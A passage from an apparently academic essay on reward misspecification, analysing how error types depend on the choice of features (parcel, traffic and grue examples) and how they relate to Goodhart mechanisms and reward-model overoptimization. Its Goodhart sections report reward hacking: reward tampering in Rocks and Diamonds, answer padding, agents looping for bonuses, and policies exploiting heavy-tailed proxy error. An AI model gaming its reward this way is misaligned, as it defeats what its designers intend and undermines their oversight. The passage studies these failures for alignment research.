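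Reward data can also fail to show how groups of raters disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of preferences requires rankings of at least three answers. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters then split evenly on every pair. They also split evenly if half rank the answers B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The natural compromise is B in the first population and A in the second, but single comparisons from anonymous raters look the same in both.

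### Which data expose which errors

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues leave rewards that are weighted sums of features to future work, but their approach suggests when data could reveal each type of error. Data reveal an error if they are inconsistent with the faulty reward.

| Error in the reward | Demonstrations expose it if | Comparisons expose it if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The wrong weights favor a different behaviour | The behaviours trade the features off |
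| Wrong or missing feature | The expert gives up some of the recorded features for the missing one | The behaviours match on the recorded features and differ on the missing one |
| Scope error | The expert enters the neglected states or pays to avoid them | Some of the runs reach those states |
| Harmful shaping | The bonus makes a loop better than what the expert does | One run contains the loop and the other doesn't |

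In the earlier driving example, an expert's choice of B shows only that the smoothness weight is between 0.5 and 2.5. Error-free comparisons of B with drives that are both slower and jerkier don't narrow this range, because B wins under any positive weights. Noisy comparisons can provide more information, but they also need to cover different trade-offs between speed and smoothness. If the faster drive is always 2 units faster and 1 unit less smooth, the data determine only twice the speed weight minus the smoothness weight. That difference is 1 whether the speed and smoothness weights are 1 and 1 or 2 and 3.

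In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure how much a designer could lose because of the remaining ambiguity. They choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the data, whereas most methods pick one of those rewards arbitrarily and act as if it were true. Suppose the very fast, jerky policy D is available and the smoothness weight could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. Choosing B loses at most 1.5 compared with the best policy, while choosing D could lose 20.5. A learner that settled on a weight of 0.6 would choose D. If even the smallest worst-case loss is too high, the designer needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

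Scope errors persist wherever the data contain no relevant behaviour. Inverse reward design has the same limit, since a proxy written for dirt and grass provides no evidence about lava. However, an expert can reveal something about a place by avoiding it. If she takes six steps on dirt, at −1 each, to avoid two squares of lava, each lava square must be worth −3 or less. But if lava was never on a route she would otherwise have taken, even millions of demonstrations would not determine its reward.

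A missing feature is harder to notice, because the learner can often explain its effect with the features it has. If raters care about accuracy and the reward model records only length, the model will fit well as long as accurate answers tend to be longer. Pairs of equally long answers would reveal the problem, because the model would predict an even split while raters might choose the accurate answer 90% of the time. The missing information may also come from earlier observations. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model that uses only the current observation can't distinguish some histories that people would judge differently. More comparisons would make that failure easier to see, but correcting it would require a richer set of inputs.

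## Whether the error types depend on the choice of features

Deciding that a reward lacks a feature requires a list of the features it should have. A designer can usually write the same reward using any of several lists, and the type of error can change with the list.

### One error under four descriptions

Suppose a delivery company wants its vans to deliver as many parcels as possible. City customers pay $2 per parcel and rural customers pay $1, and the company trains its routing software to maximize income. If a is the number of city parcels and b the number of rural ones, the true reward is a + b and the proxy is 2a + b.

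| Plan | City parcels | Rural parcels | True reward (total) | Proxy (income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The software picks plan 1, although plan 2 delivers more parcels.

If the features are the number of city parcels, a, and the number of rural parcels, b, the true reward is a + b and the proxy is 2a + b. The error is then a misweighting, because the proxy counts each city parcel twice. If the features are instead the total u = a + b and the city parcels v = a, the true reward is u and the proxy is u + v. The proxy now has a superfluous feature, a bonus for city parcels. With other choices of features, the same error becomes a missing feature or a substitution.

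| Features | True reward | Proxy | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, rural | city + rural | 2 × city + rural | Wrong weight |
| Total, city | total | total + city | Superfluous feature |
| Income, rural | ½ × income + ½ × rural | income | Missing feature |
| Total, income | total | income | One feature in place of another |

The argument that the type depends on the features has four premises:

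1. To classify an error, we compare the features that carry weight in each reward. The same features with different weights make a misweighting, and different features make an ontological error.
2. All four pairs of features carry the same information. For example, the number of city parcels is income minus the total, and the number of rural parcels is twice the total minus income.
3. Switching pairs doesn't change what either reward function assigns to any plan.
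4. Neither the task nor the two reward functions single out one pair as correct.

If all four hold, the type of error isn't a property of the two reward functions alone.

The second and third premises are arithmetic. One way to reject the first is to pool all the features and allow weights of zero, but then every substitution or omission would be a misweighting, and ontological errors would disappear as a type. For example, the velocity proxy would give commute time a weight of zero, and the COVID proxy would do the same for political cost. Most replies therefore dispute the fourth premise. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* makes no claim that depends on that premise, since it introduces the types only to help readers interpret the nine proxies.

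The parcel example generalizes to any two rewards that aren't multiples of each other, because a reversible change of features can turn their two lists of weights into any other two lists that aren't multiples of each other. The choice of features also changes the apparent size of the error. The angle between the true weights and the proxy weights is 18° with city and rural parcels as features, 45° with total and city parcels, and 90° with total parcels and income.

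### Two extreme choices of features

In a finite environment, a designer can always give every combination of a state and an action its own feature, and the weights are then the rewards. Any two reward functions use the same features, so every error is a weight error. For example, if a traffic proxy ignores local streets, the weights for delay on those streets are 0 when they should be negative. A missing political cost becomes a set of wrong weights, one for each situation in which the rules are unpopular.

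This works only if the state includes everything the true reward depends on. Suppose customers care how long a parcel has waited, but the state includes only its current location. Two situations can then have the same state but different true rewards, and any set of weights will give them the same reward.

At the other extreme, the designer can use the true reward as a feature, along with whatever else the proxy needs. The true weights are then 1 for that feature and 0 for all the others. Any proxy that isn't a multiple of the true reward has to give weight to some other feature, which is superfluous. The only weight errors left are a zero or negative weight on the true reward.

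These two extremes show that the same difference between a proxy and the true reward can count entirely as weight error or entirely as feature error, depending on the choice of features. Neither extreme is a practical way to design a reward. In the first, a grid with 100 squares and four actions would need 400 weights, and getting one right would not help the designer choose the others. In the second, the designer would have to know the true reward to use it as a feature, and so would not need a proxy.

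### Goodman's "grue"

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since the 1950s, when Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

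Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself count against it. The word "bleen" can be defined like "grue" but with the colours exchanged. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would then need a date to define "green", since a green object is one that is grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

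Whether an error counts as a scope error also depends on the choice of features. Suppose a city wants to reduce delay on all roads, but its proxy penalizes only highway delay. Take as features the total delay d (highway plus street) and the difference g (highway minus street). Highway delay is then (d + g)/2, so the proxy now covers every road but includes a superfluous feature, g. Each pair of features can be defined equally simply from the other, even though g looks contrived.

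Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, notes that Goodman tested only a handful of formal theories of evidence, and proves a much more general result. If evidence sometimes favors one hypothesis over another without logically settling the matter, no rule for identifying those cases can treat all properties alike. For any evidence and hypotheses without special logical connections, Titelbaum constructs a language in which swapping certain words turns each hypothesis into the other but leaves the evidence unchanged. A rule that treated all properties alike could not count the evidence as favoring either hypothesis. Any preference for "green" over "grue" must therefore come before the evidence.

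Reward learning has the same difficulty. Suppose the data show only that delivering one city parcel and no rural ones is worth 1, and a learner chooses the weights with the lowest sum of squares that fit the data. If the features are city parcels and rural parcels, it chooses weights of 1 and 0, so a rural parcel is worth 0. If the features are total parcels and city parcels, it chooses 0.5 and 0.5, so a rural parcel is worth 0.5. The data contain nothing about the value of rural parcels, so the choice of features determines it.

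### Miller's weather reports

David Miller's 1974 argument is closer to the reward case because it concerns the size of errors. Pavel Tichý had suggested measuring how far a false description is from the truth by counting its mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates Miller's objection with an example in which the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Miller defines two new conditions: the weather is "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither.

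| Report | Mistakes | The same report in the new terms | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The best report in the ordinary terms is the worst in the new ones. As with "grue", the ordinary terms can equally well be defined from the new ones, since the weather is rainy if it is both hot and minnesotan or neither.

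A change of features in a reward function is usually numerical, and Miller extended the argument to numbers in 1975. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, gives an example with two quantities, x and y, which could be the velocities of two objects. The new quantities are p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x.

| | x | y | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
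| Theory 1 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
| Theory 2 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |

Theory 2 is closer to the truth about both x and y, but theory 1 is closer to the truth about both p and q. The translation back, x = q − 2p and y = 2q − 3p, has the same form.

Judging proxies by their number of wrong weights has the same problem, because the count also depends on the choice of features. The parcel proxy has one wrong weight if the features are city and rural parcels, but two if they are total and income.

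### Whether some features are more natural

The best-known reply to Goodman, which David Lewis developed in 1983, is that some properties are more natural than others. On this view, "green" picks out a real similarity between objects and "grue" doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same reply to Miller, which is that some terms "carve reality at the joints". Britton's *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties* likewise argues that solving Miller's problem requires a metaphysical account of when properties are identical.

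Titelbaum objects that natural properties help only if we can tell which ones they are. Observations don't come with a list of them, so we would have to judge which list the evidence favors, and that judgment already requires such a list. Titelbaum concludes that what evidence favors usually depends partly on the person weighing it. A defender of natural properties could point to clues, such as which properties take part in causes and effects, but someone still has to decide how to interpret them.

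For reward functions, naturalness gives a reason to dismiss contrived features such as highway delay minus street delay. But it doesn't decide between the four pairs of features in the parcel example, because a company might well record city parcels, rural parcels, totals and income. It may also favor the wrong features. The philosopher David Armstrong looked to fundamental physics for the natural properties, and by that standard velocity is a better feature than commute time, even though the planner cares about commute time.

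Tichý gave a different reply in 1978. He argued that the two weather languages aren't really equivalent in meaning, because a possible state of the weather is partly identified by which other states are one step away from it, and those differ between the two languages. This reply doesn't carry over to reward functions, because each plan gets the same number from both versions of the parcel proxy.

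The error types could still describe how a designer went wrong, even when they don't describe the resulting function. One manager might overestimate the importance of city parcels, while another uses income because the accounts department already tracks it. They end up with the same proxy by making different mistakes, so they need different advice for next time.

### What the instruments settle

Designers use the features their instruments record, and these may provide a standard for comparison. Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, makes a similar argument against Miller. Eyre codes hot, rainy and windy each as 1 or −1, defines "minnesotan" as hot × rainy and "arizonan" as hot × windy, and assumes that measurements of temperature, rain and wind have independent errors of equal size.

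A temperature error then affects all three of the new variables, so a single error explains why the report "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan" is wrong about all three. Once Eyre allows for these correlations, the three false reports get penalties of 4, 8 and 12 in both languages, which restores the ordinary ranking.

Eyre acknowledges that other assumptions about the errors can reverse the result. If independent instruments measured heat, minnesotan weather and arizonan weather, Miller's ranking would be correct, so the correct ranking depends on the instruments rather than the language.

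The error type in the parcel proxy also depends on the choice of features. If each van counts its own deliveries, city and rural parcels are the obvious features, and the error is a misweighting. If the depot counts every parcel and a city office counts city parcels, the features are total and city parcels, and the proxy has a superfluous city bonus. Two companies with the same goal and the same proxy could therefore classify the error differently. Within one company, though, the way parcels are counted may determine the features clearly enough for engineers to discuss the error type.

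### Whether the repairs differ

Designers can repair errors by reweighting the features, measuring something new or measuring more widely, but classifying errors by their repair doesn't separate the different labels in the parcel example. Halving the city weight, deleting the city bonus and replacing income with the total all produce the same reward function, which the company can calculate from any of the four pairs of features.

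The repair depends on how the true reward relates to the available records.

| Relation between the records and the true reward | Repair |
|---|---|
| The true reward is a weighted sum of the recorded features | Change the weights |
| It can be calculated from them, but not as a weighted sum | Change the formula |
| Two situations with the same records have different true rewards | Record something more |

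The parcel proxy is in the first row. The language-model reward for answers that are both short and correct is in the second row, because no separate weights on "short" and "correct" can replace it. If the company also cares about damaged parcels but doesn't record them, its error is in the third row.

Reversibly replacing the features with weighted sums of them never moves an error to another row. Other reversible changes can move an error between the first two rows. Suppose the true reward for a single car is minus the time it takes to drive a kilometre, which is 100 seconds at 10 m/s and 50 seconds at 20 m/s. If the designer records speed, no weight on speed gives the right reward, so the formula has to change. If the designer records seconds per kilometre instead, a weight of −1 is enough. No reversible change moves an error out of the third row, because rewriting the records can't recover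 information they don't contain.

By this test, the velocity proxy could be in either the second or the third row. In the earlier example with one car held on the ramp, the average velocity was 12.6 m/s and the average commute was about 124 seconds. If all ten cars drove at 12.6 m/s, the average commute would be about 79 seconds. A planner who records only average velocity needs new data to tell these cases apart. A simulator that tracks every car already has that data, so only the formula needs to change.

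The repair test is less useful for separating scope errors from missing features, since both can require new records. Placing sensors on local streets extends an existing measurement only if highway delay and street delay are one quantity, and the "grue" example shows that logic alone can't decide whether they are. The two errors still differ in practice, because the city can buy more of the sensors it already uses but may have no idea how to measure political cost.

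### Features that people share

Designers can also find out which features matter by asking the people whose goals the reward should express. Andreea Bobu and colleagues have worked on robots that learn a new feature from a person, who moves the robot's arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to well away from it.

Bobu and colleagues have also studied how a robot can detect when its hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it can express, is inadequate. The robot estimates how well any of these functions explains a person's corrections and learns less from corrections that none of them explains well.

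Suppose a robot arm's only features are its speed and its height above the table. Someone keeps pushing it sideways, away from a laptop, which changes neither feature. Every set of weights gives the old and new paths the same score, so none can explain the pushes. If the pushes also happen to raise the arm slightly, a robot that assumes its features are complete may wrongly infer that the person wants it higher.

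Replacing speed and height with two different weighted sums of them wouldn't hide the problem, because the robot could still express only the same reward functions. The test therefore depends less on the choice of features than the label "ontological error" does. But a poor fit might also mean that the person's corrections are careless, and a good fit doesn't prove the features are adequate, since the person may not yet have corrected anything that would reveal a missing one.

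Asking people which features they use also doesn't guarantee a unique list. A dispatcher might think in terms of total and city parcels, and a driver in terms of city and rural parcels, although both want the company to deliver as many as possible. Shared features are useful in practice because they make it easier for people to explain and correct a reward, but they don't make one description of the parcel proxy truer than the others.

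### What stays the same

A change of features leaves the ranking of policies alone. Suppose φ is the list of features and w the list of weights. If a designer replaces φ with Mφ, where M is a reversible matrix, the weights have to become (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The matrices cancel, so every state and action keeps its old reward:

(Mᵀ)⁻¹w · Mφ = w · φ

Writing the same reward with different features doesn't change a policy's visit counts or its value. Under all four pairs of features, plan 1 earns more income and plan 2 delivers more parcels. The choice of features also doesn't affect which policy is best under each reward, how much true value is lost by optimizing the proxy, or whether the two rewards are hackable. Distances between rewards stay the same too, if they are calculated from the rewards themselves instead of from their weights.

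All of this requires the weights to change along with the features. In the parcel example, weights of 1 and 1 on city and rural parcels express the true reward. If an engineer switches the features to total and city parcels but keeps the weights at 1 and 1, the software goes back to maximizing income.

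## Whether each error type leads to a particular Goodhart mechanism

Renaming the features can change the type of an error, but most designers rarely change their list of features. Within a fixed list, the type of error might still predict which Goodhart mechanism will follow. If it does, a designer could prepare for a particular failure before training.

Wrong weights seem to lead to regressional Goodhart, because the proxy still rewards everything the designer wants and the error acts like noise. Suppose speed and smoothness vary independently across candidate driving policies, with normal distributions of equal variance, and the designer values them equally. A proxy that gives smoothness 0.6 times the weight of speed has a correlation of 0.97 with the true reward. Policies that score 3 standard deviations above the mean on this proxy average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean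 on the true reward, so the wrong weight does very little harm here.

A wrong feature seems to lead to causal Goodhart. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a language model rewarded for length pads its answers. A scope error seems to lead to extremal Goodhart, because the agent leaves the states for which someone chose or checked the proxy. Reward cycles also seem to be cases of extremal Goodhart. A bonus for riding towards the goal tracks real progress until the agent learns to ride in circles.

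Each of these pairings of error types with Goodhart mechanisms has at least one good example, but so do other pairings. For instance, Garrabrant's example of regressional Goodhart is using height as a proxy for basketball ability, where the error is in the choice of feature rather than its weight.

### Gaps between levels of specification

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) gives a related mapping. It distinguishes five versions of an agent's objective. The ideal specification describes the designer's wishes perfectly. The model specification is the best proxy that the chosen formalism allows. The design specification is the reward the designer writes, the implementation specification is the code that runs, and the revealed specification is the objective one could infer from the agent's behavior. Problems arise where one version differs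 from the next.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Goodhart mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism can't express the designer's wishes exactly | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer writes a worse proxy than the formalism allows | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | A flaw in the code lets the agent tamper with its reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The agent behaves badly even though the code is right, for example by exploring unsafely | None assigned |

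They treat the boat that circled a lagoon as a case of extremal Goodhart by regime change. Following the racetrack is only a local maximum of the game's score, and the agent finds a higher one in a part of the game that nobody designed the score for.

They also classify side effects as extremal Goodhart, but attribute them to model insufficiency. Suppose a reward doesn't depend on whether a vase breaks. The designer's preferred behavior gets the highest possible score, but so does the same behavior with a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other.

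Tampering with the reward function is a case of causal Goodhart. In the Rocks and Diamonds environment, the goal is to deliver diamonds, but the agent can change the reward function so that it gives reward for rocks. The reward then rises without any change in the number of diamonds delivered.

This mapping doesn't support the natural pairings. If the formalism allows any reward function over the states, then wrong weights, missing features and scope errors are all failures to write the best available reward, so all should be extremal. If it allows only weighted sums of a fixed list of features, the mapping nearly reverses the natural pairings. A missing feature then belongs to the gap between ideal and model and should be regressional, while wrong weights belong to the next gap and should be extremal.

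Krakovna and Kumar have doubts about the same boundary. They point out that a poor formalism could depart systematically from the designer's wishes and so cause extremal effects. They are also unsure where adversarial Goodhart belongs, since an adversary can exploit any difference between the goal and the proxy.

### Each error against each mechanism

Testing the pairings properly means looking for examples of every combination.

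| Error | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The top-scoring driving policy is slightly too jerky | A cleaner with no spare time gives up an undervalued room entirely | No pure case, because raising a wanted feature still helps if nothing else changes | City parcels count double, so drivers record rural parcels as city ones |
| Wrong or missing feature | A coach picks basketball players by height | The agent raises average velocity by parking cars on the ramp | A model pads its answers | Loan applicants change an input that doesn't affect their prospects |
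| Scope error | The program that does best on a few random tests is partly lucky | A robot designed for dirt and grass meets lava | Diverting cars lowers highway delay but not the number of trips | Drivers slow down only near speed cameras |
| Harmful shaping | Choosing soccer robots by goals plus ball touches favors those that happen to touch the ball a lot | A bicycle rides in circles to collect a bonus for progress | Strong teams touch the ball often, but a robot that vibrates against it scores no goals | An opponent leaves the robot alone with the ball, far from the goal |

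Many of these examples are invented, so the table shows which combinations are possible but not how common they are.

The extremal case of wrong weights depends on a limit. Suppose a cleaner has 10 hours to divide between the attic and the kitchen. An hour in the attic is worth 1 and an hour in the kitchen is worth 1.2, but the proxy assigns an hour in the kitchen only 0.8.

| Attic hours | Kitchen hours | Proxy value | True value |
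|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

While the cleaner has unused hours, working more raises both the proxy and the true value. Once all 10 hours are in use, the only way to raise the proxy is to move time from the kitchen to the attic, which lowers the true value. The error in the weights is the same throughout, but the two values start moving in opposite directions when the hours run out.

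Wrong weights can also come close to causal Goodhart. Suppose the true reward is 1 per unit of smoothness and 0.1 per unit of speed, but the proxy gives 1 per unit of each. Suppose also that skilled drivers are both faster and smoother, so drivers who are one unit faster are on average 0.8 units smoother. Their true reward is then 0.9 higher on average. A driver who gains one unit of speed by pressing the accelerator, without becoming more skilled, raises the true reward by only 0.1.

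Statisticians call the regressional case of a scope error overfitting, and Gao and colleagues describe it as a special case of Goodhart's law in their 2022 work on overoptimization. Suppose each of 100 programs would pass 70% of all possible tests, and a developer runs each on its own random sample of 20. The best program has a 97% chance of passing at least 18 of its 20 tests. If it does, a developer who chose it for that score would expect it to pass at least 90% of all possible tests, but it would pass only 70%.

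Average velocity is a wrong feature, but its failure isn't causal. A car that drives faster finishes its trip sooner, so raising velocity normally shortens commutes. The measure fails when the agent starts parking cars, which is a change of regime. One could also call this model insufficiency, since the same formula gives each car's travel time throughout and only the average is misleading.

Displaced congestion fits two mechanisms. One is causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's test, because the problem appears only when a planner acts to lower highway delay, not when the planner selects days when it is already low. Highway delay and total delay are both low on days when few people travel, so a planner who selects days with low highway delay will also find low total delay. Diverting cars, however, lowers highway delay without reducing the number of trips.

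But the earlier traffic figures also support an extremal reading, because a moderate intervention on the proxy helped and only the larger one did harm. Diverting 5,000 cars lowered total delay from 40,000 to 38,000 hours, while diverting 15,000 raised it to 50,000 hours.

Whether an error leads to adversarial Goodhart, the last column of the table, depends on which other agents are present. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant subdivide adversarial Goodhart by the behavior of the regulator and the agent. Any of the four errors can attract an adversary, but only if someone gains from exploiting it. If no driver gains from the parcel score, nobody has a reason to falsify the records, however wrong the weights are.

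### The argument from invariance

The parcel proxy provides a more general argument against matching each error type to one mechanism. Its error can be described as a wrong weight, a superfluous feature, a missing feature or a substitution, but training produces the same failure under every description. A rule that matched types to mechanisms would therefore have to assign all four the same mechanism. The highway example extends the argument to scope errors, since a change of features can turn a scope error into a superfluous feature. The rule would then assign every type the same mechanism, so knowing the type wouldn't help predict the mechanism.

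The argument applies to a reward that is already fixed. While a program is still learning the weights from data, the choice of features can also affect the failure.

One could still defend the match between error types and mechanisms as only a tendency. Designers usually record quantities that people care about rather than choosing features at random, and for such quantities some errors may lead to some mechanisms more often than others. This is plausible because an agent loses no reward by giving up a feature that the proxy omits, so it should push omitted features to their limits more often than features that merely have the wrong weight.

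I think this reply is correct, but it only addresses how often an error becomes extremal. It doesn't explain why wrong weights should lead to regressional Goodhart or wrong features to causal Goodhart. The 2022 tally can't confirm even the weaker claim, because it is a count of harmful proxies, not of mechanisms.

### How thick the tail of the error is

Some of the strongest mathematical results about Goodhart's law concern the error, meaning the proxy minus the goal, and especially how often it takes extreme values, without distinguishing between error types. A distribution has a light tail if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution, and a heavy tail if they stay fairly common, as in a power law, where doubling a value divides its probability by a fixed factor.

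El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze a metric equal to the goal plus an error independent of the goal. They keep only the candidates with the highest metric and study how the correlation between metric and goal among those candidates changes as the selection becomes stricter. They call this a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation approaches zero, and a strong one if it becomes negative.

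*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines these terms by what happens to the goal. In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal vanishes, but the average value of the goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, the average stays below some level short of the maximum. In the strong case, it approaches its minimum. The same example can therefore get a different label under these definitions than under others.

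| Goal | Error | Average goal as selection becomes stricter | By the 2024 definition | By the 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the overall average | Strong | Weak |

The correlation turns negative in the power-law case because candidates that need a larger error to reach the threshold also overshoot it by more on average. Suppose the metric has to reach 10. A candidate with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, while a candidate with a goal value of 1 needs only 9. Under a power law, the expected overshoot is proportional to the error required. If the probability density falls with the fourth power, the overshoot is half the required error, so among candidates that pass, the expected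 metric is 15 for a goal value of 0 and 14.5 for a goal value of 1.

How much selection is safe depends heavily on the tail of the error's distribution. Suppose the metric and the goal start with a correlation of 0.99. For a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least the top 14% of candidates. For a normal error, their formula allows selection down to roughly one candidate in 50 billion before the correlation weakens badly. Their rule for power-law errors can be too cautious if the goal also has a heavy tail. In one of their examples, trouble began at about one candidate in four million, although under their rule selection would have stopped at one in 256.

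Heavy-tailed error also makes the KL penalty ineffective, a common safeguard meant to keep a language model close to its original behavior. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while being no more useful than the original model.

A policy can raise its average proxy reward by giving rare outputs with huge errors slightly more often. Suppose it gives outputs with an error above 1,000 once in every 1,000 answers, which raises the average by at least 1. If the original probability of an error above t is 1/t³, the KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.013 nats, and it approaches zero as the outputs get rarer and their errors get larger. If the tail is light, with an original probability of e^−t, the same change produces a divergence of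 about 0.99 nats, and using rarer outputs doesn't reduce it.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

They also sampled scores from two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's results on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text with extreme scores. Giving the best text they found as 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores are evidence, but not proof, that the error is light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

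### When the error depends on the goal

Independence matters as much as the tail. Suppose the goal has a normal distribution with variance 1. The proxy is exact for unusually good and unusually bad answers, but for answers with a goal value between −1 and 1 it has a normal error with variance 4. This proxy is unbiased and its error has a light tail. Even so, nearly all the very highest scores belong to mediocre answers, because only they can get a lucky error. The average goal can't go much above 1, however strict the selection. (Kwa and colleagues, who constructed the example, give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the least luck.)

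Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case where a lighter-tailed error leads to a lower goal value. In their example, large errors tend to occur where the goal value is small, so selecting for the metric drives the goal value towards zero. With a minimum error of 1 and a threshold of 10, the average goal value is roughly 0.01 if the error's density falls with the third power and 0.001 if it falls with the fourth. Large errors are rarer with the lighter tail, but they occur in candidates with even lower goal values.

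These results help to explain why the type of error is a poor guide. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the error is

error = (proxy weights − true weights) · features

so its tail comes from the features whose weights differ. The error can be light-tailed or heavy-tailed whether the designer calls it a wrong weight or a missing feature.

Suppose the number of city parcels has a heavy tail and the number of rural parcels varies independently with a light tail. If the goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible in total, but the proxy counts city parcels twice, the error equals the number of city parcels. Selecting for the proxy still raises the goal, because a plan with a huge number of city parcels also delivers a huge number in total. Describing the error as a superfluous city bonus obscures this, because it makes the example sound like the heavy-tailed case in which selection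 achieves nothing. If the company instead wants only rural deliveries, but the proxy adds city and rural parcels together, the error is again the number of city parcels. The goal is now light-tailed and independent of the error, so under very strict selection the average goal falls back to its level without selection. The outcomes differ because the same error relates differently to each goal.

One wrong number can still cause a severe failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to like what they have already seen. The metric and the goal used the same formula, except that the metric greatly underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the version with the highest metric scored only 986. The wrong number isn't a reward weight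 in the strict sense, because it changes how users' tastes develop. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the example as compelling evidence about real systems.

### How hard and in what way the agent searches

The same proxy can also show different mechanisms at different stages. In the cleaning example, the proxy and the goal conflict only once the agent uses all its hours. Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. A designer can estimate regressional Goodhart from familiar cases, but extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change as the system becomes more powerful.

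The Goodhart mechanism also depends on whether the agent selects among existing options or intervenes to change them, which the reward formula doesn't specify. Choosing the longest of several ordinary answers can improve quality even when adding words to one of them wouldn't. Krakovna and Kumar suggest that regressional and extremal Goodhart matter more for selection, such as a designer's choice among reward functions, while causal Goodhart matters more for an agent that controls its surroundings.

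### Reading mechanisms from a curve

Gao and colleagues came closest to separating the mechanisms experimentally. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true ("gold") reward and had it label pairs of answers. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized against the proxies.

Their measure of optimization, d, is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

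gold score = d × (α − β × d)

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and returns to its starting value at d = 10. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. The best-of-n formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the two coefficients as different Goodhart mechanisms. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line, and the paper attributes the gold score's lower initial slope, α, to regressional Goodhart. It attributes most of the later decline, β, to extremal Goodhart, as the answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. It expects causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in these curves, and it assumes that the models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart.

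They argue that normal noise alone would make the gold score rise steadily with the proxy score, so something else must cause the decline. They allow that the noise might not be normal, in which case it could be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence between error and goal is the more likely explanation, because the open reward models looked light-tailed. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't.

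If the error is independent of the goal, selecting answers with high proxy scores can't push the average gold score below its starting value, however heavy the error's tail is, because a better answer always has a better chance of being selected. A gold score well below the starting value would therefore show that the error depends on the goal. A decline that stays above the starting value is compatible with either independent or dependent error.

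Even if the interpretation is right, it doesn't connect mechanisms to error types. Gao and colleagues describe extremal Goodhart both as a failure outside the training data, which sounds like a scope error, and as a failure to depend on relevant features. Their proxies are neural networks without a list of features, so nobody can easily tell which error each one contains.

The interpretation can be tested. They calculate that, if both coefficients stay the same from round to round, collecting fresh labels in k rounds of training would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k and leave the α term unchanged. New data should therefore reduce the extremal part but not the regressional part.

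### Measurements since 2022

Researchers have since measured overoptimization in more settings but haven't sorted it by error type. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that it also occurs when developers train a model directly on preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data.

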